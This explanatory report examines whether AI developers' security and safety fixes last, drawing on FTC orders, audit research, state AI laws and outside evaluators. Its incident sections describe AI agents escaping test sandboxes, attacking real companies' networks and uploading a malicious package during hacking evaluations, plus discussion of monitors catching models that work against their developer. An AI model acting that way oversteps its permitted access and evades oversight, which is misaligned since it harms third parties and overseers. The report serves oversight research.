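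So far the new requirements are stricter than the old ones. In 2025, OpenAI listed limits on internet access as one possible safeguard in an appendix of illustrative examples. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described training frontier models without live internet access as the responsible approach. When OpenAI announced the rewrite in August, eWeek wrote in *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) that the bigger test would be whether the next framework made the emergency safeguards permanent.

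The way a company publishes its commitments affects how easily readers can spot changes. Anthropic publishes most new versions of its policy with the changes marked, so a reader can find an altered footnote within minutes. OpenAI's rules from August are spread over several posts, and OpenAI can describe a weaker rule in a later post without mentioning the earlier one. Companies now also write separate documents to comply with laws that require a published framework, as OpenAI (2026) did in May, giving readers another text to compare.

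### xAI's honesty threshold

xAI, the developer of the Grok models, waived a rule almost as soon as it had published one. In August 2025 its framework set a numerical limit: the company would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. Gallagher reports that a week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI's explanation was that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.

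One could defend the waiver if MASK mainly measured false statements in conversation, which a programmer may never see. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control of a model is arguably greater when it acts on its own, as coding models do. xAI's explanation, as Gallagher reports it, includes no substitute test for coding models and no date for one. Granting the waiver in the first week also suggests that xAI hadn't decided which models the limit was for.

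xAI's wording left room for this. In the passage that METR reproduces, the framework outlines thresholds and procedures that xAI "may utilize". A company that promises only what it may do hardly needs exemptions.

### Research systems without the product's safeguards

In its technical report on the July 2026 breach, OpenAI wrote that research workloads "often do not include the production safeguards" it uses for customers. Those safeguards include classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions to stay within bounds, and an optional second model that reviews actions needing extra permissions. OpenAI tested them after the breach and found that the classifiers would have flagged the hacking evaluation as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the product's standing instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold.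 The reviewing model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

OpenAI had to switch off the classifiers to measure the models' full hacking ability, but it had less reason to switch off the reviewing model, which could stop an agent from attacking the company's own network without preventing it from solving the exercise.

This gap is an exemption only if a rule required these safeguards in research, and it isn't clear that one did. The 2025 framework required some security controls during development, such as isolating workloads. But for models below the Critical level, it required safeguards against misuse only for outside release, and safeguards against misalignment only for large-scale use within the company. A test run doesn't clearly count as either. The missing safeguards therefore look like the case in the last row of the table of shrinking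 promises, because OpenAI had built controls for its products but hadn't extended them to research that had become just as dangerous.

It seems feasible for a developer to record each case where it runs a safeguard on a model in one place and leaves it off in another, and to answer the five questions for each case. Treating every gap in a rule's coverage as an exemption would be unworkable, because most rules in a company don't apply to most of its systems. For the hacking evaluations, the entry under "substitute" would have been the sandbox. That substitute failed when agents got out of the sandbox in May, so whoever had signed the entry would have had a reason to reconsider it before July.

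OpenAI has since written down part of this in a November 2026 post. It says it relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring during research, when it is less certain how a model will behave, and more on alignment and product controls as the model gains wider access. It requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. Its internal Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, so the post doesn't commit OpenAI to having anyone outside the project approve them.

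## Outside enforcement and inspection

In August 2026 OpenAI decided for itself that its new security requirements were in place, and in September another model escaped. Critics usually propose an outside check. Such a check can make a fix last only if the outsider can see the control, knows enough to judge whether it works, is independent enough to report that it doesn't, and can make a lapse worse for the company than maintaining the control would have been. For example, the inspectors at the US weapons laboratories could see and judge a good deal, but had no formal part in closing their own findings.

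Technology companies under orders from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) resemble AI developers more closely than a weapons laboratory does. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive business practices. It generally can't fine a company for a first deception, so it negotiates an order that typically runs for 20 years. If the company breaks the order, the FTC can seek penalties.

### Twitter under a federal order

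In early 2009, intruders twice took administrative control of Twitter. One of them used a password-guessing program, which worked because an administrator's password was a common dictionary word. The FTC's complaint alleged that almost all of Twitter's employees had administrative control of its system. The FTC's order of March 2011 required Twitter to run a comprehensive security programme and have an independent assessor examine it every two years for ten years. The order also barred the company for twenty years from misleading users about security.

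In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million for breaking that order. Between 2013 and 2019 it had asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to protect their accounts, then let advertisers use this information to target ads. More than 140 million people had provided it. The penalty was for deception rather than a lapsed safeguard, so it is weak evidence about the security programme itself. But the practice continued through several of the assessor's two-year periods, and the public learned of it only when Twitter disclosed it in October 2019.

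The evidence about the security programme comes mostly from Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker whom Twitter hired to run its security in late 2020 and dismissed in January 2022. In a complaint to federal agencies that July, he alleged that Twitter had never complied with the 2011 order and that about half of its employees could get into its live systems and user data. Twitter replied that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his account was full of inaccuracies. If he was right, the company had failed for a decade to fully fix the excessive access that the FTC recorded in its first complaint.

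In July 2020, hackers phoned Twitter employees, pretended to be from the IT department, and used the access they gained to hijack the accounts of Barack Obama, Joe Biden and others. New York's financial regulator investigated and found that Twitter had had no chief information security officer for the seven months before the attack.

Zatko told senators that the FTC was out of its depth against large technology companies and had to let them assess their own compliance. He also said that a one-off fine of $150 million would not have worried Twitter's executives much. The fine was about 3% of the company's 2021 revenue.

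In one episode, the FTC order does seem to have protected a control. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022, he told staff to give outside journalists full access to its internal systems. FTC chair Lina Khan told Congress in 2024 that long-serving security employees stepped in and arranged supervised access instead. They might have refused without the order, but it gave them a legal reason to refuse, and they saw the request months before any assessor would have heard about it.

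### Facebook's clean reports

The FTC's order against Facebook took effect in August 2012. It required a privacy programme and an outside assessment every two years, and Facebook hired the accounting firm PwC to do the assessments. In its report for the two years to February 2017, PwC concluded that Facebook's privacy controls were operating with sufficient effectiveness.

In December 2015, in the middle of that period, a newspaper reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica was using data gathered through a personality quiz on Facebook. The quiz had collected information on up to 87 million people, most of whom had never taken it. Facebook told the firm to delete the data but did not tell the users. The affair became a scandal only in March 2018, and PwC's favourable report contained no warning of it.

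The order's wording made that result likely. It required the assessor to judge whether the programme Facebook had designed was working, so the assessor could pass every control on Facebook's list without asking what was missing from it. Megan Gray, a lawyer who had worked at the FTC, made a similar criticism in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), arguing that these assessments weren't audits in the ordinary sense because they could rest on what the company's managers told the assessor.

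In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the order. The FTC alleged, among other things, that the company had let apps collect data about users' friends against those users' wishes and had screened app developers poorly. The penalty was about 9% of the previous year's revenue, yet Facebook's share price rose when news of the penalty leaked.

The revised order let the FTC approve and remove the assessor, who now had to gather evidence instead of relying primarily on management's assertions. It also required Mark Zuckerberg to certify compliance personally, with possible criminal liability for a false certificate. In May 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme, and proposed tighter restrictions. Meta, as Facebook's parent was now called, dismissed this as a political stunt. The programme may not have got worse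 since PwC assessed it, because a stricter assessor would have found more faults even if nothing had changed.

Even so, the most specific allegation about a security control again came from a dismissed insider. Attaullah Baig, a former head of security at Meta's WhatsApp, sued in September 2025. He alleged that about 1,500 engineers had unrestricted access to user data and could copy it without leaving a trace, in breach of the FTC's order, and that managers punished him for raising it. Meta denied the claims and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Zatko and Baig both had a grievance, so their allegations aren't proof, but both described the kind of problem that engineers discuss every day and that an assessor reading policy documents may never hear about.

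### What inspections and fines have changed elsewhere

A sample of two companies is too small to show whether outside checks work on average. Researchers have run experiments on such checks in pollution control and workplace safety, where they can measure the results.

Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire and pay their own pollution auditors, much as Facebook hired PwC. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with 473 of these plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund, and sent other engineers to repeat some of the measurements. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, when the true figure was 59%. Under the new one, auditors were about 80% less likely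 to report a reading as within the limit when it was over, and the plants cut their pollution. This is strong evidence that auditors' independence matters, but the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement was due to payment alone.

Increasing inspections without changing the penalties achieved less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), by the same researchers, reports an experiment in which Gujarat's regulator roughly doubled its inspections of randomly chosen plants. Average pollution hardly fell. The regulator usually punished only extreme polluters, so most of the extra inspections uncovered offences that went unpunished.

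A fine can deter violations at other firms if they expect to be fined too. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, studied water pollution from American paper mills. In the year after a regulator fined one mill, violations across all the mills in that state fell by about two-thirds, largely because the other mills took notice.

The best evidence on how long a single inspection works comes from California. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared workplaces that safety inspectors had picked at random with similar ones that they had not. Injuries were 9.4% lower at the inspected workplaces, and the benefit seemed to last for the roughly four years that the study covered. Four years is probably too optimistic an estimate for security, because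 an access rule on a computer network can lapse within a day, unlike a guard rail installed on an inspector's orders.

### What binds AI developers

No AI developer is known to be under an FTC-style order to maintain a security programme. The table lists the main legal duties that apply now or soon will.

| Source of the duty | Demands on security | Proof that a fix still works | Enforcement by December 2026 |
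|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's restructuring agreements with California and Delaware | Directors consider only the mission in safety and security decisions; a nonprofit committee oversees them and can halt releases | None specified | The committee has formally asked for two delays |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish and follow a framework that covers protection of unreleased model weights | The developer reviews its own framework each year | Complaints by watchdogs; no reported penalty |
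| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Largely the same as California's | One independent audit, when a developer becomes large enough | Not yet possible |
| EU AI Act with its code of practice | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models and the hardware they run on | Under the code, outside security reviews and attack exercises | Fines possible since August 2026; none reported |

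The restructuring agreements date from October 2025, when OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation under a nonprofit foundation. The attorneys general of the two states obtained 20 concessions, which the advocacy group Not For Private Gain (2026) has tracked. The strongest concession concerns the nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee, which can require safeguards and stop a release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that the committee had twice formally requested a delay and that its questions had delayed other models.

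On paper, that committee can impose a larger cost than any regulator in the table. But the July breach happened during research, long before a release, and it isn't publicly known whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the committee had its own staff to support its part-time members. All of those members except Kolter also sat on the company's board in September, so most of them were overseeing a board they belonged to. Not For Private Gain campaigned against the restructuring and is inclined to see the worst, but OpenAI could answer most of its questions by publishing the committee's terms and budget.

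Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, which gives it a reason to promise less. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote a separate Frontier Governance Framework to serve as its framework under the law. Not For Private Gain calls it a watered-down version of the older Preparedness Framework. The new framework leaves out the rule about halting development at the Critical level and says only that OpenAI "may" seek outside input. If OpenAI breaks a promise in the Preparedness Framework, it may therefore face bad publicity but no fine.

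The law's reporting duty is also narrow. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out that California, New York and Illinois define a reportable incident in the same way, and that three of the four categories require actual harm. One of those three covers stolen model weights, but only if the theft leads to death or injury. A foreign state could therefore steal a developer's best model without the developer having to report it under these laws until someone was hurt.

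The fourth category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count. Arnold and Llerena thought in July that the Hugging Face breach arguably did not qualify, mainly because of the risk condition. Even a mandatory report would need little more than a date and a short summary, and would not have to cover whether earlier repairs had failed. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that state senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, regards this gap as a mistake. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a stronger bill by Wiener that would have required yearly outside audits.

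OpenAI wants the law to go further. In a post that August, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it asked for mandatory monitoring of models in training and better protection against models that get around internal controls. A month later, the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing new models without the risk assessments it had promised to publish (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

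WTOP News' *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York's law requires a single independent audit, when a developer grows large enough to qualify. This adds a little outside inspection, but one audit can't show that a fix lasts. Illinois will require an audit every year, and its framework rules cover the security of model weights. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* explains that the full reports will go to the state's emergency agency and attorney general, and the public will see redacted summaries. These audits would be the first compulsory repeat checks on a US developer's safety framework, but they start only in 2028. They also test whether a company follows its framework, which is close to the question PwC answered favourably about Facebook.

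The European Union comes nearest to requiring proof. Its AI Act requires adequate cybersecurity for models that pose systemic risk, and the July 2025 code of practice gives the details. A company that signs the code has to state which attackers its defences should stop, arrange outside security reviews where needed, and run frequent attack exercises. It also has to report a serious security breach, including the theft of model weights, within five days. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign, though the Act still applies to Meta. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The duties apply to models that a company puts on the European market, so it is debatable how far they cover a research model like the one that led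 the July breach.

### California goes to court

The first serious legal test of a frontier developer's security relies on older, broader laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and public nuisance. The state argues that the breach was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state says in its complaint that OpenAI told it the company had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

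Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI laboratory has found, and pointed to the company's published reports and stronger safeguards. L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that Bonta's office complains OpenAI hasn't answered its detailed questions. No court has ruled on these claims.

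The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation it proves. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost each defendant $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. A court could count in other ways, and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices. It also wants a court order to change how the company works, and this is the request that could affect whether fixes last. Such an order could include a weak assessment clause like Facebook's from 2012 or a stronger one like Facebook's from 2019.

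On 29 September 2026, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed a two-page accord with President Trump. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, an internal team should check that controls work and that the company has fixed the problems it finds. An outside auditor should also assess the controls, and an independent board committee should see that repairs happen. The accord describes a lasting fix better than any of the American statutes does. It is voluntary, though Trump called it morally binding.

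### Inspectors inside the companies

Since July 2026, outsiders have had more access to AI developers than any of these laws requires. The terms differ a great deal.

| Arrangement | Scope | Publication and redaction | Security fixes in the remit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, after the breach: six days on site | How the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, 7–13 July | Their own public report | No, explicitly excluded |
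| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, pilot review: 21 July to 11 August | The system that monitors agents inside the company | A 61-page internal report and a broad public summary; OpenAI could redact, and the reviewers couldn't separately disclose the redactions | They found weaknesses but did not verify the repairs |
| METR at Anthropic, since October: six staff | Risks, incidents and the company's practices | No veto; narrow redactions, which METR can question in public | Possibly, but no published duty to re-test them |
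| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire at OpenAI, since November | Alignment and monitoring of models in training and internal use | Independent reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential material | Monitoring, in part; network controls not mentioned |

The investigation after the breach did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards, the extent of the compromise or OpenAI's planned repairs, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). The three investigators were unpaid. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts with the models' raw reasoning, more than they could read in the time available, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three, later wrote that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's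 "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

OpenAI had the security company CrowdStrike and other advisers check its understanding of what the models did in OpenAI's network and at Hugging Face. That would help establish what had happened, but OpenAI has not described it as a later test of the repairs. METR had proposed a broader investigation, summarised in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, that would include assessing whether a developer's planned countermeasures would reliably address the root causes. Investigators would need to run the models involved, interview staff and search the training data, which could take weeks or months.

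The pilot review went further into OpenAI's systems, with access to internal code and documentation. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the review assessed the monitoring as it stood on or before 21 July, while OpenAI was expanding it. Some of the findings may therefore have been out of date by the time the public read about them in October, and the public had no independent test of the later version.

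At Anthropic, METR's staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, but they cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three levels of access that Anthropic is developing, of which only the lowest requires evaluators to get Anthropic's approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking considerable control over what reviewers could publish because they feared leaking trade secrets. Both companies also choose their reviewers, the same arrangement that produced flattering readings in Gujarat, though METR's right to publicly object to a redaction is some protection.

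OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that evaluators would get "employee-like access" too. The terms announced on 16 November fall short of that. Apollo, which has a team of six for four months, will examine whether training encouraged models to work against OpenAI and whether monitors would notice, and will publish two reports. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

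Apollo's rules on talking to staff matter most for finding a lapsed fix. Suppose an OpenAI engineer mentions over lunch that a team has switched off one of the two network controls from August. If OpenAI has not approved that engineer for contact, Apollo has to involve the company before any substantial conversation. Apollo can't publish what it heard unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. The terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* allow Apollo to report that OpenAI declined to confirm something. OpenAI can't demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

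Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, and that it expects to give them deeper access over time. Mother Jones questioned whether the assessments are independent at all. Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the limits Mother Jones lists mostly come from the announcements themselves.

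The restriction on staff contact matters because network logs don't show everything. An assessor with free access to staff or Slack might have heard about the agents' message board before the leaders of OpenAI's July response did, while one limited to approved researchers could easily have missed it.

### Four levels of assurance

Readers of these reports need a way to tell a six-day visit from a real audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how much confidence an audit can justify, not how safe the company is.

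Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. At AAL-1, which they describe as the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mostly judge a particular system. At AAL-2, auditors need more non-public information, trust the company's statements less, and examine the whole organisation. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at AAL-3 or AAL-4. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

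The six-day investigation at OpenAI would be AAL-1 at best, since it covered one week of agent behaviour and depended on transcripts that OpenAI supplied. METR's position at Anthropic has some features of AAL-2. That comparison is loose, because neither company has published an audit with an agreed level.

Under the proposal, an audit's conclusions would state their assumptions and expire automatically when those no longer held. Auditors would examine slow-moving matters such as governance periodically, return after a major release or incident, and use automated checks for settings that can drift from day to day. In the invented company, a finding that two people must approve access to the model weights would expire when the weights moved to a new storage system. PwC's conclusion about Facebook had no such condition, and neither does a certificate that a developer shows a customer.

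The proposal warrants some caution because its many contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which would do more of this work if developers adopted it. Those staff also know better than most what they can't see with their current access. The proposal partly addresses the conflict of interest by calling for a body to audit the auditors, disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors.

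### When the inspector is the target

An organisation that inspects several developers holds secrets from all of them. In a post of 31 August, METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In March, a researcher was running agents on a personal cloud server through a largely AI-written web application. The application had a flaw that silently switched off its login check. An attacker found the flaw and obtained an access key to a developer's public models by asking one of the agents for it. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 in credits that the developer had given METR for free.

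METR didn't notice at first because its evaluations normally use enormous amounts of computing and produce many strange errors. The credits were free, so no bill arrived, and this kind of key could not have a spending limit.

In May, attackers who may have been looking for access to frontier models probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. During the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a route into a database of unpublished evaluation results, some of which came from sensitive models and should not have been there. METR believes the attackers stole no sensitive information in either incident. It took the exposed service offline along with nearly everything else, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An outside researcher found and reported the bug, and METR took the service down again.

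OpenAI had a similar experience when it restored Artifactory in July. METR had less excuse for missing the problem in one way, because it inspects other organisations' safeguards professionally, but it was also small and had not yet hired a security lead. It has since hired one and moved its public applications to an environment separate from its internal systems. The separation is the more durable fix, because a mistake in a public application should no longer expose internal data. METR says its description of the new measures was accurate on 30 July and that the measures may change.

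These incidents give developers a reasonable argument for limiting what inspectors take away, but a weaker one for limiting what they see. During the pilot review at OpenAI, the reviewers worked on company devices that never left the building, and METR's staff at Anthropic use Anthropic's hardware. Such arrangements let an inspector read internal messages or test a network block without copying anything to a server that METR has to defend.

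## What the public record shows across AI developers

No outsider is known to have tested the same security fix twice at a frontier AI developer and published both results. Two such tests would be the best evidence of whether a fix had lasted, as they were at Livermore, where the guards did well in 2006 and badly in 2008. The public has only weaker evidence about AI developers, which the table lists from weakest to strongest.

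| Evidence | What it can prove | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A promise | The company knows about the problem and has said what it will do | The 2023 commitments to the White House; much of OpenAI's August 2026 plan |
| The company's statement that it kept the promise | Little by itself, though a detailed statement gives outsiders something to check | OpenAI's statement that its new requirements were in place; Anthropic's August 2026 account of its repairs |
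| A repeat incident | Protection was inadequate that day, though not whether a fix had lapsed | OpenAI's escape of September 2026; xAI's trouble with Grok in July 2025 |
| One outside test | A control worked, or didn't, on the day of the test | The pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring |
| The same outside test, repeated | Whether the control still works and roughly when it stopped | No known public example |

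A repeat incident is evidence against a fix. If no repeat is known, the fix may be working, nobody may have attacked, or a repeat may have gone unnoticed.

### Points for published documents

Fifteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023, including one to protect unreleased model weights. Apple joined them in 2024. According to the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulation covered substantially the same issues. A California law has addressed the security of unreleased weights since January 2026, so a company could argue that its commitment to protect them has expired.

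Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken from the original wording of the commitments. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest. A company got a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed it had done what the indicator described. The researchers didn't use leaks or press reports.

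Three indicators covered model weights: keeping them in a secure environment, running a programme to detect insider threats, and limiting access to staff who need it. The average score was 22.9%, the lowest for any of the eight commitments. The next lowest, for rewarding outsiders who report flaws, was 34.4%.

The average score for weight security differs between versions of the paper. The conference version gives 22.9%, while another version gives 16.7% in its text and 17% in its abstract, although the scores in its table also average 22.9%. The difference comes entirely from Palantir, which Wang and colleagues gave full marks by default in the table because they didn't consider it a frontier developer. If Palantir gets zero instead, the average is 16.7%. Leaving it out gives 17.8%, which is probably the fairest figure. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest among the other companies,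 with two points out of three each.

A low score may reflect secrecy instead of neglect. A company that publishes nothing about its programme against insider threats scores zero even if the programme is excellent, and companies have a good reason to publish little, because details could help a thief. Only one of the eight commitments called for public reporting, and it didn't concern model weights. Small differences in wording also affected scores. OpenAI got the point for limited access because it had described an internal tool that controls who can reach the weights. Anthropic had also described tools for managing access but didn't specifically mention weights, so it didn't get the point.

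Secrecy can't fully excuse a low score, since at least one company had published enough to satisfy each indicator. But a high score doesn't prove much, because the study measures whether companies had publicly stated that they kept a promise. Anthropic, for example, got its point for insider threats because its safety policy indicated that it had a programme for them, and nobody checked how well the programme worked. The study was also done only once, so it can't show whether any of the safeguards lasted.

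More recent ratings don't fill the gap. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine developers using public material and a survey that five of the companies answered. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. None of the 37 indicators specifically measures the security of weights or internal systems, and the evidence ends on 3 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face breach. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research group FAR.AI, reports direct outside tests, but they measure how cheaply an attacker can get a model to help with an attack, not how well the company protects itself.

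### xAI's instructions for Grok

The best-known repeat incidents outside OpenAI happened at xAI and involved the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives its chatbot before each conversation. Anyone who can edit this text can change the chatbot's behaviour for every user, so a company needs to control who edits it, much as it controls who can copy its weights.

In February 2025, users found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, said that an employee had made the change without asking anyone and that the company had reversed it. On 14 May, somebody changed the prompt for Grok's reply account on X, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said that this change was also unauthorised and that whoever made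 it had bypassed the company's review process for prompts.

The second change was a recurrence. Whether a fix had failed is less clear, because after February xAI announced little beyond the reversal. If xAI introduced the review process after February, its fix was one that a single person could bypass. If the process already existed in February, it had now failed twice.

In May, xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, add checks so employees couldn't change them without review, and have a team watch Grok's answers around the clock.

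Late on 7 July, an update to the software behind Grok's reply account restored some old instructions, including ones to match the tone of the posts Grok was answering and not to worry about offending people. Grok then praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI switched off the account's replies about 16 hours after the update.

The three promises failed in different ways. xAI published prompts, but readers couldn't tell from them what the software would add. The promise of review was probably irrelevant as worded, since it was meant to stop employees from editing the prompt on their own, and this update seems to have been an ordinary, authorised code change. A broader rule would have covered everything that can alter the prompt. Monitoring was the clearest failure of a promised fix at xAI, because the team was supposed to catch this kind of output whatever the cause. By xAI's account,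 staff noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, yet the replies continued into the afternoon, so either the team wasn't fully in place or it couldn't act quickly.

xAI also had trouble keeping passwords private. In May 2025 the security journalist Brian Krebs reported that an xAI employee had left a digital key to unreleased models on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The key still worked almost two months after a security company had warned the employee. In July Krebs reported that a US government employee had published another xAI key there. None of xAI's promises about Grok dealt with keys, and the company isn't known to have made any public promise after the first leak, so here the fix was missing as far as outsiders can tell.

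### Anthropic's published code

Anthropic has also repeated a mistake. When it launched its programming tool Claude Code in February 2025, the download included a source map, a file from which anyone can reconstruct the original code. Anthropic removed the file, but on 31 March 2026 it released another version with a source map, exposing about half a million lines of code. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release, and said that no sensitive customer data had leaked and that it was introducing measures to prevent a repeat.

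An automatic check that blocks any release containing such a file would take little work to add. Anthropic may have added one in 2025 and later lost it, which would be a relapse, or it may only have deleted the file. Anthropic isn't known to have announced a lasting fix the first time, so it is safer to describe the check as missing than as lost.

A few days before the second leak, Fortune reported that nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model, were openly accessible through the system the company used to run its website. A check on software releases would not have prevented that leak, which came from a different system. It also would not have stopped the outsiders who reportedly used a contractor's access to reach Mythos Preview the following month.

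### Four intrusions during tests

Anthropic discovered its more serious incidents through its own review of 141,006 test runs. It began the review on 23 July, stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day, and had found three intrusions by the next day.

In all three cases, Claude was supposed to break into a fictional target inside a closed network, but the network was connected to the internet. Anthropic considers the impact of Claude Opus 4.7's case the most serious. The model broke into a real company with the same name as its fictional target and reached a database holding several hundred rows of live data. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public library of Python software, and 15 real systems ran it within about an hour. An unreleased model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was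 real. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time it published hadn't noticed anything.

The earliest of the three intrusions in the July report dated from April 2026, but the review had missed one from January. In August, while collecting records for METR to examine, Anthropic found runs that its AI-assisted search had overlooked. They contained this fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

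Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

The four incidents happened before the repairs of July and August, so they show a missing control rather than the failure of a promised repair. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The company had no reliable way to confirm that the environment was sealed and no monitoring that could intervene during a run.

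Anthropic had run a large security programme that spring. From early April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, cut the number of accounts with permanent access to systems holding model weights, and blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default. Teams had to meet strict criteria before returning to their usual work, and most had done so by early summer. Anthropic says it overlooked evaluations in this programme, especially those run by other firms. The new traffic block may have been irrelevant even if it worked perfectly, because the open connection was in a partner's test environment.

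### The testing partner

All four intrusions happened in tests built by Irregular, and OpenAI's models had also attacked a real website from one of Irregular's environments. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* therefore treats the incidents as one supply-chain problem rather than four separate model failures. That fairly describes the open connection. Because the incidents share a supplier, they may count as only one piece of evidence about how well developers secure their tests, even though they involved several developers.

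Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives the company's own explanation. Its engineers had checked whether the fictional company's name belonged to anyone, but missed a little-known website. In a handful of runs, fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, models attacked that site instead of the simulated target, usually after hundreds of steps. The tests are full of simulated attacks, so ordinary monitoring software raises alarms about nearly everything. Irregular also typically returns results within 48 to 72 hours.

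Irregular traces the issue to a single evaluation scenario, but Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of the three incidents it reported in July. Irregular may mean only the scenario with the shared name, which is the focus of its post. The discrepancy matters for the fix because withdrawing one scenario would not close an internet connection that other scenarios also used.

Irregular disabled the affected evaluation, expanded its manual reviews and set up an internal team to challenge its assumptions about containment. It also plans to check fictional names again before each run, because someone could register a matching website at any time, making an earlier check out of date even if Irregular had changed nothing.

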